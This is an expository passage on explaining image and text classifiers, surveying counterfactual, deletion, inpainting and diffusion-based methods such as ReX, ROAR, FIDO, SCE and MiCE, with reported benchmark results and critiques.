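*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a tool that searches for small regions of an image that are sufficient for its classification. In ReX, an explanation is a set of pixels that preserves the class when every other pixel is set to a fixed value, and from which no pixel can be removed without changing the class. Finding such a set exactly is intractable, so ReX approximates it in two stages.

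In the first stage, the program cuts the image at random into four rectangles and tests which combinations are enough to keep the original class. A rectangle's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest sufficient combination that contains it. If the upper left and lower left are enough together but not separately, each has a responsibility of ½. The program then cuts the responsible rectangles into four again, keeping any partner they need visible, and continues until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels. It repeats this from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results into a map. In the second stage, it starts from a fully masked image and restores pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

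Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other methods on four datasets. The other methods only rank pixels, so the team applied ReX's second stage to those rankings too. The table gives the average size of the resulting region on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and processes them as a set.

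| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM (uses the network's inner layers) | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE (averages over random coverings) | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX found the smallest regions on all four datasets with all three networks. It is designed to find small regions, so the more independent evidence comes from pictures with added black patches that didn't change the class. With ResNet-50, 97% of ReX's region lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods. The results were mixed when the researchers compared the regions with outlines that people had drawn around the objects. On one dataset, 64% of ReX's region fell inside the outline, compared with at most 33% for the other methods, but on another dataset Grad-CAM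 and LIME did slightly better than ReX.

One image can have several sufficient regions. In a picture of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough to produce the classification "bus". The front tyre alone was not enough, but the front tyre and a small piece of the rear one were. As with anchors, finding one sufficient region doesn't show which others would also have been enough.

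### Pooling the answers to find shortcuts

We can't tell from a single flip whether the classifier usually relies on the removed object. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, therefore pool the flips from many images. A segmentation model divides each image into named segments such as "rock" or "tree". Their method blurs, recolours or refills one segment at a time and records the segment's name if the class flips. A CoF table lists how often each name was recorded.

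They tried this on a network that recognised actions such as climbing and fishing. All the climbers in its training pictures were on rock faces, while those in the test pictures were on indoor walls. Accuracy was 99% in training and 21% in testing. In the table for climbing, rock accounted for 46% of the flips, and the next entry, trees, accounted for 12%. The table thus exposed the shortcut, and they needed only the training pictures to make it. But rock occurs in most climbing pictures and often fills much of the frame, so it would probably rank high even if the network were no more sensitive to rock than to anything else.

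A second experiment shows why this matters. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a set of horses and zebras, and trained a network to tell the two animals apart. Removing a watermark caused a flip in only 1.2% of all images, well behind trees (5.3%) and grass (4.6%). They then divided the number of flips by the number of times each segment appeared:

| Segment | Share of all images in which editing it flipped the class | Share of its appearances in which editing it flipped the class |
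|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | 1% or less | 23.8% |
| Rock | 1% or less | 21.7% |
| Sand | 1% or less | 21.2% |
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |

The watermark ranks first by the second measure, but only narrowly, so someone who hadn't planted it would have little reason to single it out from banners and rocks. The researchers had also told the segmentation model to look for watermarks. CoF tables are therefore more useful for testing for a suspected shortcut than for discovering one nobody suspected.

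### Deletion and insertion curves

Many methods rank the pixels instead of selecting a region. To test a ranking, researchers delete the pixels from the most to the least important and plot the class's score. If the ranking is good, this deletion curve falls quickly. The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so it should rise quickly. The area under each curve summarises the result. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, uses these areas rather than minimal masks because they don't depend on a chosen score threshold.

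Suppose a picture of a dog has four equally large segments, which a method ranks as face, body, grass, sky. The classifier might give these scores for "dog":

| Segments deleted or inserted | Score after deletion | Score after insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 (face) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 (and body) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 (and grass) | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 (and sky) | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) = 0.24 for deletion and 0.25 × (0 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.45) = 0.71 for insertion. If the method had ranked the segments in the opposite order, the two areas would swap.

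Chockler and colleagues divide the areas by the score of the intact image, so an insertion area can exceed 1 if some parts of the image lower the score for the class. With ResNet-50, ReX had the largest insertion area on all four datasets. With the vision transformer, LIME beat ReX on all four, even though LIME's regions were larger.

They also argue that a low deletion area isn't always a good sign. A picture of a starfish had an excellent insertion area of 0.97 but a deletion area of 0.32, because it contained four separate sufficient regions and the classifier's score stayed high until most of them were deleted. The objection is fair, because redundancy is a property of the image and the classifier, and a ranking shouldn't score worse because of it.

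A deletion curve can also fall for reasons other than the importance of the deleted pixels. GradientSHAP, which ranks pixels using the classifier's gradients, had the best deletion area on ImageNet with ResNet-50 (0.10, against 0.34 for ReX). Yet 29% of the image had to be restored, starting with its top-ranked pixels, before the original class came back. Those pixels are scattered, so deleting them leaves many small holes, which may confuse a network wherever they are.

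### When the patch causes the flip

The main objection to all the methods above is that they treat a covered region as an absence of information, but the classifier still receives a complete grid of pixels, some of which now form a grey square, a blur or a black patch. Its training data contained few such pictures, if any, so its output for them may be erratic. The patch may also count as evidence for another class. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a region painted green, which could suggest grass and so raise the score of "giraffe". A change in the predicted class therefore does not show that the hidden content was the reason for the original classification.

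Sara Hooker (not the Hooker who criticised shuffling), Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on pictures altered in the same way, reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, so loss of information can't explain the original network's fall to 0.5%.

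In their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), they used each method to rank the pixels of every training and test image. They then replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour and trained five new networks from scratch on the result. If the ranking is good, even the new networks should do badly. Three common methods based on the network's slopes, including integrated gradients, did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets, although they had seemed to work without retraining. Two methods that combine the slopes from many noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

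Hooker and colleagues used a simulation to show how a test without retraining can mislead. Only four of the 16 features carried information, and they removed the 12 useless ones first, which is the worst possible order. The original model's accuracy soon fell anyway. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) examined which labels replace the original predictions when parts of an image are removed. They blacked out small squares in 10,000 ImageNet pictures and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A picture of a flatworm with random squares missing was classified as a "crossword puzzle", which the pattern of holes resembles. The predictions flipped rapidly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. By the time a quarter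 of the picture was black, most of the new labels had little to do with its content. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

The bias also affects explanations that rely on deletion. When LIME was run on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked regions agreed hardly more than random choices would. Deleting the top-ranked regions flipped ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate whether the ranking came from the network's own LIME explanation, the explanation of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, the explanation of a vision transformer, or chance. The deletion test therefore couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

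The bias can also consistently favour one label. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. This matters for semifactuals as well as counterfactuals. If black patches push the classifier towards "healthy", a healthy scan that keeps its label under them is weak evidence of which parts mattered, while a tumour scan that keeps its label is much stronger evidence.

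### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to vary the fill. Dabkowski and Gal switched at random between a blurred copy and noisy colours during training, so that their mask network couldn't adapt to either. Vermeire and Martens repeated the chihuahua search with blurring and random pixels, and the explanation included the nose each time. This agreement rules out the influence of one particular colour, but not of the patch's outline. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that replacing pixels with a fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information, because the pattern of missing pixels is also informative. A useful control is therefore to put patches of the same shape on parts of the picture that shouldn't matter. If these change the class as often as the original patch did, the change is probably due to the patch itself rather than to what it covers.

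Cropping can test whether a region is sufficient for a classification without filling in the deleted pixels. Dabkowski and Gal cut out the smallest rectangle containing the region, enlarge it to the size the classifier expects and check whether the predicted class stays the same. But the enlargement changes the object's scale and often its proportions, and cropping can't test the effect of removing a region from the middle of the image.

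Retraining a classifier on images with parts missing effectively reduces the bias. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares missing, LIME explanations of the retrained model were clearly better than random ones. But as with tabular data, the result describes the retrained classifier rather than the original.

ROAR also has problems as a way of ranking methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that for three of the methods, including integrated gradients, accuracy on small pictures didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that a new network can often recover what is missing. When the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, its ROAR result improved to match the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirms that ROAR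 persistently favours blurry maps, so a good result may partly reflect smoothness.

Vision transformers allow a more direct solution. They process a picture as a set of patches, each tagged with its position, so a program can leave patches out instead of painting over them. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a transformer treated this way mostly kept its predictions when large parts of the picture were missing, and when a prediction did change, the new label was usually related to the old one. Its LIME explanation also beat the other three. Where it is available, leaving patches out is the best of these remedies because it doesn't change the trained model. However, it doesn't help with convolutional networks, and it requires access to the model's input stage, which a customer or outside auditor may not have.

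Sridhar and colleagues correct the output instead. Their method, MCal, replaces the classifier's scores z for a damaged image with Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected class matches the class of the intact image as often as possible, with a separate correction for each share of missing pixels. With two classes, each correction has only six numbers to fit.

They measured the bias by how far deletion shifts the overall frequencies of the classes, with 0 meaning no shift. On one of their medical image sets, the shift was 0.170 without a remedy, 0.150 for a transformer modified to ignore missing patches, 0.097 with the average colour as the fill and 0.009 with MCal. The small benefit from the modified transformer suggests that Jain and colleagues' good results may not hold for every dataset. Retraining still did best on the brain scans.

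MCal takes little compute, but it conflicts with the purpose of deletion because it is trained to restore the original class even when the missing patches hide the tumour and the class should flip. With so few parameters, it probably corrects mainly the general lean towards "healthy", but it may also suppress some correct flips. Restoring the overall class frequencies doesn't show that the individual classifications are right.

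All these remedies leave a gap in the picture or change how the model deals with one. Another approach fills the gap with generated content that fits its surroundings, so the classifier receives something closer to an ordinary photograph.

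## Does filling the gap with plausible content give a better answer?

When a generative model (an inpainter) fills the gap, the classifier reacts to something that could have stood there. Since many things could have, the ideal result is an average over all of them:

P(c | rest) = Σ over fillings r of P(r | rest) · P(c | rest and r)

P(r | rest) is the probability of filling r given the visible part of the picture, and P(c | rest and r) is the classifier's score for class c once r is in place. Suppose someone hides the drake's head in a picture of a drake on a pond. The inpainter might draw a drake's head in 60% of its attempts, a female duck's head in 30% and plain water in 10%. If the classifier's scores for "drake" in those three cases are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.61.

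Inpainting applies the conditional draw from the section on tables to pixels, and it has the same weakness. If the rest of the picture determines what the hidden part looked like, the inpainter reproduces that part and the classifier's average output hardly changes, even when the classifier relies on that part alone.

### Searching for regions with an inpainter

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use an inpainter to look for the two kinds of region that Dabkowski and Gal had defined, destroying and sufficient. Their method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of staying in the picture. It draws a batch of random masks from these probabilities, fills the dropped pixels, runs the classifier, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. With s as the log-odds of the original class, log(p / (1 − p)), the two objectives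 are

destroying region: minimise the average of s + λ · (number of pixels replaced)

sufficient region: minimise the average of −s + λ · (number of pixels kept)

(The paper prints the two size penalties swapped, which would favour replacing everything in the first case and keeping everything in the second.) One image takes 300 rounds, or about a minute on a single graphics processor.

Destroying regions were messier than sufficient regions. ImageNet has 999 other classes, so changes to scattered pixels can shift the score away from the original class in many ways, and adversarial examples rely on the same flexibility. Chang and colleagues therefore used sufficient regions for their remaining experiments.

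They scored the regions with Dabkowski and Gal's cropping test, which rewards a small box around the region and a confident classification:

log(box's share of the picture, or 0.05 if that is larger) − log(score of the crop)

Across 50,000 ImageNet pictures, FIDO's average score (lower is better) was −0.02 when it filled the gap with its best inpainter, 0.77 with blurring and 0.84 with the average colour. The search was the same each time, so the filling explains the difference. Dabkowski and Gal's mask network scored 0.08.

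However, FIDO did badly at locating objects. Its boxes failed to match the human-drawn ones in 57% of pictures, while a box simply placed in the centre failed in 47%. Chang and colleagues reply that a classifier may need only part of an object, or may use its surroundings, such as the net around a fish. The reply is sound, because the human-drawn boxes show where the object is rather than what the classifier used.

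### The same inpainter in three older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, isolated the effect of the filling more cleanly. They took the sliding grey patch, LIME, and MP2 (their simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, which blurs), and replaced only the filling, using the same inpainter as FIDO. These are the results for 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with lower values better throughout:

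| Method | Localisation error, usual filling | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion area, usual filling | Deletion area, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and they also appeared on a dataset of places. The deletion test blanks out pixels, so it does not favor inpainting.

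Other measurements suggest why inpainting helps. LIME made 100,000 greyed-out pictures from 200 originals, and the classifier labelled about a fifth of them "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). Its labels for inpainted pictures were spread almost evenly over the classes. Jain and colleagues later found much the same skew towards a few labels when they used black squares. Greying out a patch wholly outside the object moved the score by 0.09 on average, while inpainting it moved the score by 0.04.

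Agarwal and Nguyen also tested whether the inpainter removes the object from a picture. They cut the bird out of 1,000 pictures, filled the hole in four ways and ran a different classifier on the results. It still named the right species in 26.4% of the blurred pictures, 13.3% of the grey ones, 8.9% of the inpainted ones and 4.4% of those filled with noise. Their summary, that blurred or greyed objects remain three times more recognisable than inpainted ones, is true only of blurring. Noise made the birds even less recognisable than inpainting did, but it produced pictures that look like nothing in the training data.

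They disagree with Chang and colleagues about which region to look for. An inpainter learns to complete a background from its surroundings, but finding a sufficient region requires it to invent the whole background around an isolated object. When they tried this on 50 pictures of birds, the inpainter pasted feathers and beaks into the scenery. This fault is serious, since a region can then look sufficient merely because the inpainter has copied its evidence all over the picture.

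Their benchmark results support this view less strongly. The inpainted MP2 beat FIDO on localisation (24.0% against 27.9%) and deletion (0.131 against 0.164), but so did MP2 with ordinary blurring. The advantage may therefore come from other differences between the two searches.

### Filling the gap from the foil

An inpainter fills a region with whatever is likely, which may have nothing to do with the foil. If someone asks why a bird is an auklet rather than a cormorant, replacing its head with sea doesn't help. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) instead takes the replacement from a real picture of the foil class.

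Their method splits the classifier in two. The first part turns each picture into a grid of cells, 7 by 7 in their bird experiments, with 512 numbers describing what each cell contains. The second part turns the grid into class scores. The program tries replacing each cell of the query with each cell of the foil picture, which makes 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps. It keeps the swap that raises the foil's score the most, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

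Changing the classification took an average of 2.7 swaps for handwritten digits. For birds, it took 7.4 when the foil was a random species and 5.3 when it was a similar one. The first cell chosen in the query stayed the same 78% of the time when another picture of the same foil species was used, but only 42% of the time when the foil species was changed. The explanation therefore depends more on the foil species than on the picture used to represent it, as it should.

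The method swaps numbers inside the network. The composite pictures in the paper only illustrate these swaps and are never given to the classifier. The method also doesn't distinguish between body parts, and in one case it replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, add a second network that estimates whether two cells show the same part. Each swap now maximises

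log P(foil) + 0.4 · log(estimated match between the two cells)

The program may also borrow from several pictures of the foil class. On the bird data, the matching term and this larger choice of pictures together raised the share of swaps that joined matching parts from 8.3% to 35.3%, still a minority, and cut the average number of swaps from 5.5 to 3.9. The matching term alone increased the number of swaps to 6.8, since it rules out some effective but senseless ones, while the larger choice of pictures alone reduced it to 3.5.

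### A healthy version of the same patient

In medicine, the natural foil for a diseased scan is the same scan without the disease. No such image exists, so White, Ngan and colleagues generate one in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021). Their system, CLEAR Image, extends White and d'Avila Garcez's method for tables. When a classifier labels a chest X-ray "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), a generator produces a healthy version of it. CLEAR Image divides the X-ray into segments, guided by where the two versions differ, and replaces up to four at a time with segments from the healthy version. It records which combinations change the class and fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs.

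The classification of one X-ray changed to "healthy" only after the program had replaced four segments. The regression predicted that these replacements would lower the probability of effusion to 0.08, and the classifier gave 0.09. Reporting this difference lets the user judge how far to trust the regression.

The same equation works in the other direction, from the healthy picture back to the diseased one. The fully healthy version has log-odds of −4.9, a probability of about 0.01. Restoring diseased segment 9 adds 11.7, which raises the log-odds to 6.8 and the probability above 0.99. Restoring only segment 11 also raises the probability above 0.99. Either segment is therefore enough on its own. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is the "A or B" problem from the section on breaking features. White and colleagues found overdetermination in 17% of their X-rays. Only 17% flipped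 after a single replacement, 78% needed two to four, and the remaining 5% had no counterfactual with four or fewer replacements.

On X-rays that a doctor had annotated, CLEAR Image found the affected areas better than Grad-CAM, LIME and a third method, by 27% on average. This shows agreement with the doctor, but not necessarily with the classifier. The generator also altered the entire picture, including parts unrelated to the disease, so White and colleagues kept only its changes to the lungs. This makes the explanation tidier, but if the classifier relied on something outside the lungs, such as a hospital's marker, CLEAR Image could no longer reveal it.

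### How a diffusion model edits a picture

Most recent methods redraw the picture with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise. During its training, a program adds random noise to photographs, from a trace up to pure static, and the network learns to estimate the clean originals. To edit a query towards a foil, a typical method proceeds as follows:

1. Add enough noise to the query to hide its details but not its layout.
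2. Use the diffusion model to find the small change that would make the picture look more like a real photograph.
3. Use the classifier's slopes to find the small change that would raise the foil's score.
4. Make a small change that combines the two.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone, then run the classifier on the finished picture to see whether it has flipped.

In symbols, the combined change follows

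∇ log p(x) + s · ∇ log P(foil | x)

where ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase, p(x) is the plausibility of the picture and s sets the classifier's influence. The structure resembles Wachter and colleagues' objective, with a term for the class and another that restrains it. Here the restraint is realism, and the amount of noise in step 1 controls how far the result can drift from the query.

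An ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy pictures, so its gradients on them are unreliable. Many methods therefore give it the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished picture.

### Confining the change

A diffusion model can redraw the whole image. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture of a jay that an earlier method had turned into a bulbul. The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so the result doesn't reveal which of these changes flipped the class.

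The RCSB method changes only the pixels inside a chosen region. Instead of the usual diffusion model, it uses a related model trained to turn a picture with a hole directly into a complete one, so the classifier sees intact surroundings throughout. The region can come from a map of the pixels that most affect the classifier's output, from a segmentation model that finds an object such as a zebra, or from a user's drawing. With a hand-drawn region, editing either a cat's paws or its snout was enough to make the classifier output "tiger".

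The table compares RCSB, using regions that cover 10% of the picture, with three earlier methods. The task was to turn zebras into sorrel horses and vice versa. FID measures how much the edited pictures as a group differ from real ones (lower is better), and COUT is a sparsity score from −1 to 1 (higher is better).

| Method | FID | COUT | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (squared-distance version) | 67.7 | −0.25 | 81.0% |
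| LDCE (classifier-guided version) | 84.2 | −0.06 | 88.0% |
| DVCE | 33.1 | −0.21 | 57.8% |
| RCSB | 8.0 | 0.74 | 94.7% |

RCSB also had the best FID and COUT scores in two other tasks, telling cheetahs from cougars and Egyptian cats from Persian cats, and it changed the classification of every picture in both.

Part of the lead in realism comes from leaving most of the picture unchanged. When the region covered the whole animal, FID on the zebra task rose to 32.8, about the same as DVCE's. Sobieski and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the smaller number of pictures in that test. The sparsity score stayed at 0.74 and the flip rate reached 98.9%, so the advantages in sparsity and flip rate don't depend on small regions.

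*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) tests how much of the benefit comes from confinement. Its method uses an autoencoder, without a diffusion model, to compress the picture. It pushes the compressed code towards the foil, notes which parts of the code the push affects most, and then starts again, changing only those parts. On 100 pictures from the zebra task, confinement raised the sparsity score from 0.56 to 0.81 and improved FID from 70.1 to 48.6, and 99% of the pictures still flipped. Confining edits made directly to the pixels gave the best FID, 26.8, but those pictures had more visible artefacts and a sparsity score of only 0.07. A low FID can therefore mean little more than that most of the picture is unchanged. On faces, RCSB's edits were usually more realistic, and neither method was always sparser.

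Sobieski and colleagues say that confining changes to a region permits causal conclusions about the classifier. If only the feathers changed and the class flipped, the change to the feathers did cause the flip, but the feathers may not have been the reason for the original class. When the researchers used regions of random shape and position, covering 10% to 20% of the picture, the class still flipped for between 88% and 97% of the pictures. Because the search succeeds almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence about why the classifier chose the original class.

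### When the filler misleads

The inpainter tends to redraw what it should remove, most obviously when the hole covers part of an object. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey patch on a freight car lowers the score for "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39, while the inpainter completes the car. Removing the whole object largely solves this, as the test with birds shows, and so does filling the hole with content from the foil. Neither remedy shows whether one wheel mattered, because any inpainter that can draw freight cars will put the wheel back.

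Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, in *V-CECE* (2025), warn that a diffusion model filling the gap may also add a blob that looks like a bus, leading a viewer to conclude that the classifier responds to buses. They instead edit named objects one at a time. Their program compares the objects in the query with those in a picture of the foil class and finds the insertions, deletions and substitutions that make the smallest total change, counting the replacement of one thing with a related thing as a small change. An off-the-shelf inpainter makes these edits until the predicted class changes. They argue that the inpainter's biases are the same for every classifier under test because it has not been trained on the classifier's data.

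They applied this to driving scenes labelled "stop" or "move". Volunteers watched the edits in order and marked the point at which they would have changed the label themselves:

| Classifier | Edits before the classifier flipped | Edits before people would have | Final pictures without visible faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.2 | 2.2 | 60% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.4 | 2.3 | 34% |
| EfficientNet | 6.0 | 2.7 | 30% |
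| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.2 | 1.3 | 81% |

In one scene, removing the car ahead was enough to change the classification given by people and by Claude, an older general-purpose model that can also read images. DenseNet changed its classification only after six edits, which had also removed a pavement and a building and left a halo. Spanos and colleagues conclude that the convolutional networks don't work with the concepts people use. That may be right, but faults accumulate with each edit, so a network that changes its classification at the sixth may be reacting to those faults. Even if every edit adds the same bias, the explanations will be more biased for a classifier that receives three times as many edits as another.

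The method is more convincing for finding suspicious patterns across many pictures. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, tended to switch from "stop" to "move" when the inpainter removed roadside vegetation.

Confining the edit to a region prevents all unwanted changes to the context, because the pixels outside the region stay identical. The difficulty is then choosing the region, as it was with the X-rays.

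The hardest objection to answer is that a realistic picture can hide what the classifier responded to. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that image editing and explanation have different aims. An unrealistic picture that shows which feature the classifier used is a better explanation than a realistic one that doesn't. Realism also doesn't rule out adversarial examples, because a classifier can behave oddly even on natural pictures, and a search for the smallest change tends to find those cases.

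To detect such quirks, they train a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random numbers, and count how many flips also occur in the copy. Their own method, SCE, follows the slopes of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which has fewer local quirks to exploit, and changes as few parts of the picture as it can. The paper gives the confirmed flips as a share of the successful ones. Multiplying by the flip rate gives the share of all attempts that produced a confirmed flip:

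| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 97% | 91% | 78% | 75% |
| Blond or not | 41% | 59% | 39% | 89% |
| Smiling, with a copyright tag as shortcut | 19% | 11% | 9% | 94% |
| Bright or dark square, with the background as shortcut | 3% | 9% | 9% | 96% |
| Cancer in tissue samples, with the hospital as shortcut | 17% | 41% | 47% | 53% |

The first three methods score low even though all four use a diffusion model to keep their pictures realistic, which confirms that realism is not enough. SCE leads on every task except the easiest. The test suits SCE, because SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. On the cancer samples, SCE failed to flip 47% of the pictures, but all the flips it did produce also worked on the test's imitation.

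SCE can also give more than one answer per picture by preventing each new search from repeating the previous change. For one smiling face, it found two changes that made the classifier stop labelling the face as smiling. One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other outlined the face in black but left the mouth unchanged. Few people would accept the second as a reason, and an explainer that favoured natural-looking changes might never have shown it.

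### Using the pictures to correct a shortcut

If generated pictures show what a classifier really uses, they should help to repair it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, published in October 2025, turn this into a training procedure. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues.) In their example, a classifier has to recognise blond hair, but the training data contain few blond men, so it has partly learned to tell women from men. The procedure works like this:

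1. For each training picture, SCE generates a counterfactual in the other class.
2. A teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it has not, the new picture joins the training data under its original label.
4. The program retrains the classifier on the enlarged data and starts again.

When the search for "not blond" starts from a picture of a blond woman, it sometimes produces a blond man. The teacher labels the hair as still blond, and the picture becomes a training example of the kind that was missing. Nobody has to know the shortcut in advance. By contrast, methods that give more weight to rare groups usually need labels for those groups, and they can only reuse the few blond men already in the data.

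The procedure keeps the version of the classifier whose counterfactuals the teacher accepts most often. Accuracy on ordinary validation data can't show when to stop, because those data may contain the same shortcut.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues had used the same procedure to compare SCE with the three older methods. They tested classifiers on pictures without the shortcut and measured the gain, which is the share of a classifier's errors that retraining removed. A gain of 70%, for instance, would raise accuracy from 80% to 94%.

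| Shortcut | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag on smiling faces | 38% | 3% | 8% | 70% |
| Background behind the square | 0% | 9% | −3% | 93% |
| Hospital that supplied the tissue | 7% | −4% | 16% | 22% |

This is better evidence than any realism score. A counterfactual that exploited a quirk, or showed only what the filler had made up, would give the teacher nothing useful to correct, and the near-zero and negative figures suggest that this happened with the older methods. The gains also depend on the shortcut. The squares are a toy problem. On differences between hospitals, a known problem in real tissue samples, even SCE removed less than a quarter of the errors.

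The teacher in these tests was a program that had access to the right answers. A human teacher would have to spot the change by eye, which is easy with a blond man but harder with a slight difference in how two hospitals stain their samples.

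## How are these questions put to text classifiers and language models?

A reader can easily see which words in a text have changed, but a word cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, as the brightness of a pixel can. A text classifier takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a gradient step on those tokens usually produces a value between those of two words. Most methods for text therefore delete words, replace them or rewrite the sentence, and then run the classifier again.

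### Deleting and refilling words

Suppose a review classifier labels "It is great for kids" as positive. Deleting "great" leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning, "It is for kids", but deleting "is" leaves the ungrammatical "It great for kids". If the label changes after the second deletion, the cause may be the broken grammar rather than the missing word. Similarly, covering part of a photograph with a grey patch may change its label because of the patch itself rather than what it hides.

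LIME and SHAP estimate the importance of words by masking them, so they have this problem too. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a classifier that detects duplicate questions. The classifier was 98.2% confident that "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" duplicated a similar question about a friend with serious depression. Changing "friend" to "woman" flipped the class, even though SHAP had given "friend" a low weight. Replacing "in depression", which had a high weight, with "suicidal" left the class unchanged.

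The textual counterpart of inpainting is to mask words and have a language model fill the gaps. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, first train an editor for this. They mask the words that most affect the classifier's output, put the label in front of the text, and train the editor to restore the missing words. The editor thus learns which words go with which label. To explain a classification, MiCE then works as follows:

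1. Mask some share of the query's words, starting with the most influential.
2. Put the foil in front of the text and have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. Run the classifier on each version.
4. Repeat with larger or smaller shares, up to 55%, to find a small one that still produces a flip.
5. If nothing has flipped, keep the three most promising versions and edit them again, for at most three rounds.

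On film reviews, MiCE flipped every classification and changed 17% of the words on average. On newsgroup posts with six possible topics, it flipped 99% and changed 26%. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, it flipped 92% and changed 33%. When the label was not named during training and editing, MiCE still flipped 99% of the film reviews, but the edits were twice as long.

On 76 reviews, MiCE changed 18% of the words, similar to the 15% changed by people who edited the same reviews to reverse their meaning. But MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had changed. This is not necessarily a fault, because the people's edits were meant to change the opinion, while MiCE's were meant to change the classifier's output.

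One review praised a film's acting, characters and humour and ended with "7/10". Changing only the rating, to "4/10", made the classifier label the review negative. Ross and colleagues found that, in 902 reviews whose labels had flipped after very small edits, ratings were among the words MiCE removed or inserted most disproportionately. A rating is fair evidence of an opinion, but a classifier that labels a review full of praise negative because of one number has learned a shortcut.

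MiCE takes about 15 seconds per review, and some of the changes it makes may not be necessary to change the classification.

### Rewriting to order

Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice by training GPT-2, an early language model, on pairs of similar sentences. The user chooses one of eight kinds of change, such as negation, insertion or a different quantity, and can also mark where the change should go. Polyjuice writes the new sentences without using the classifier, so someone has to run the classifier on them to find out which are counterfactuals and which are semifactuals.

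Researchers can apply one kind of change to many inputs. Wu and colleagues did this with a classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They negated the second sentence in 895 pairs that the classifier had correctly labelled neutral. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the label to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, while replacing a word like "the" with "no" did so 93% of the time. Some of the new labels may be right, but in one pair, where a woman is holding a baby by a window, the classifier labelled "No woman is looking out the window" a contradiction even though it could be true or false.

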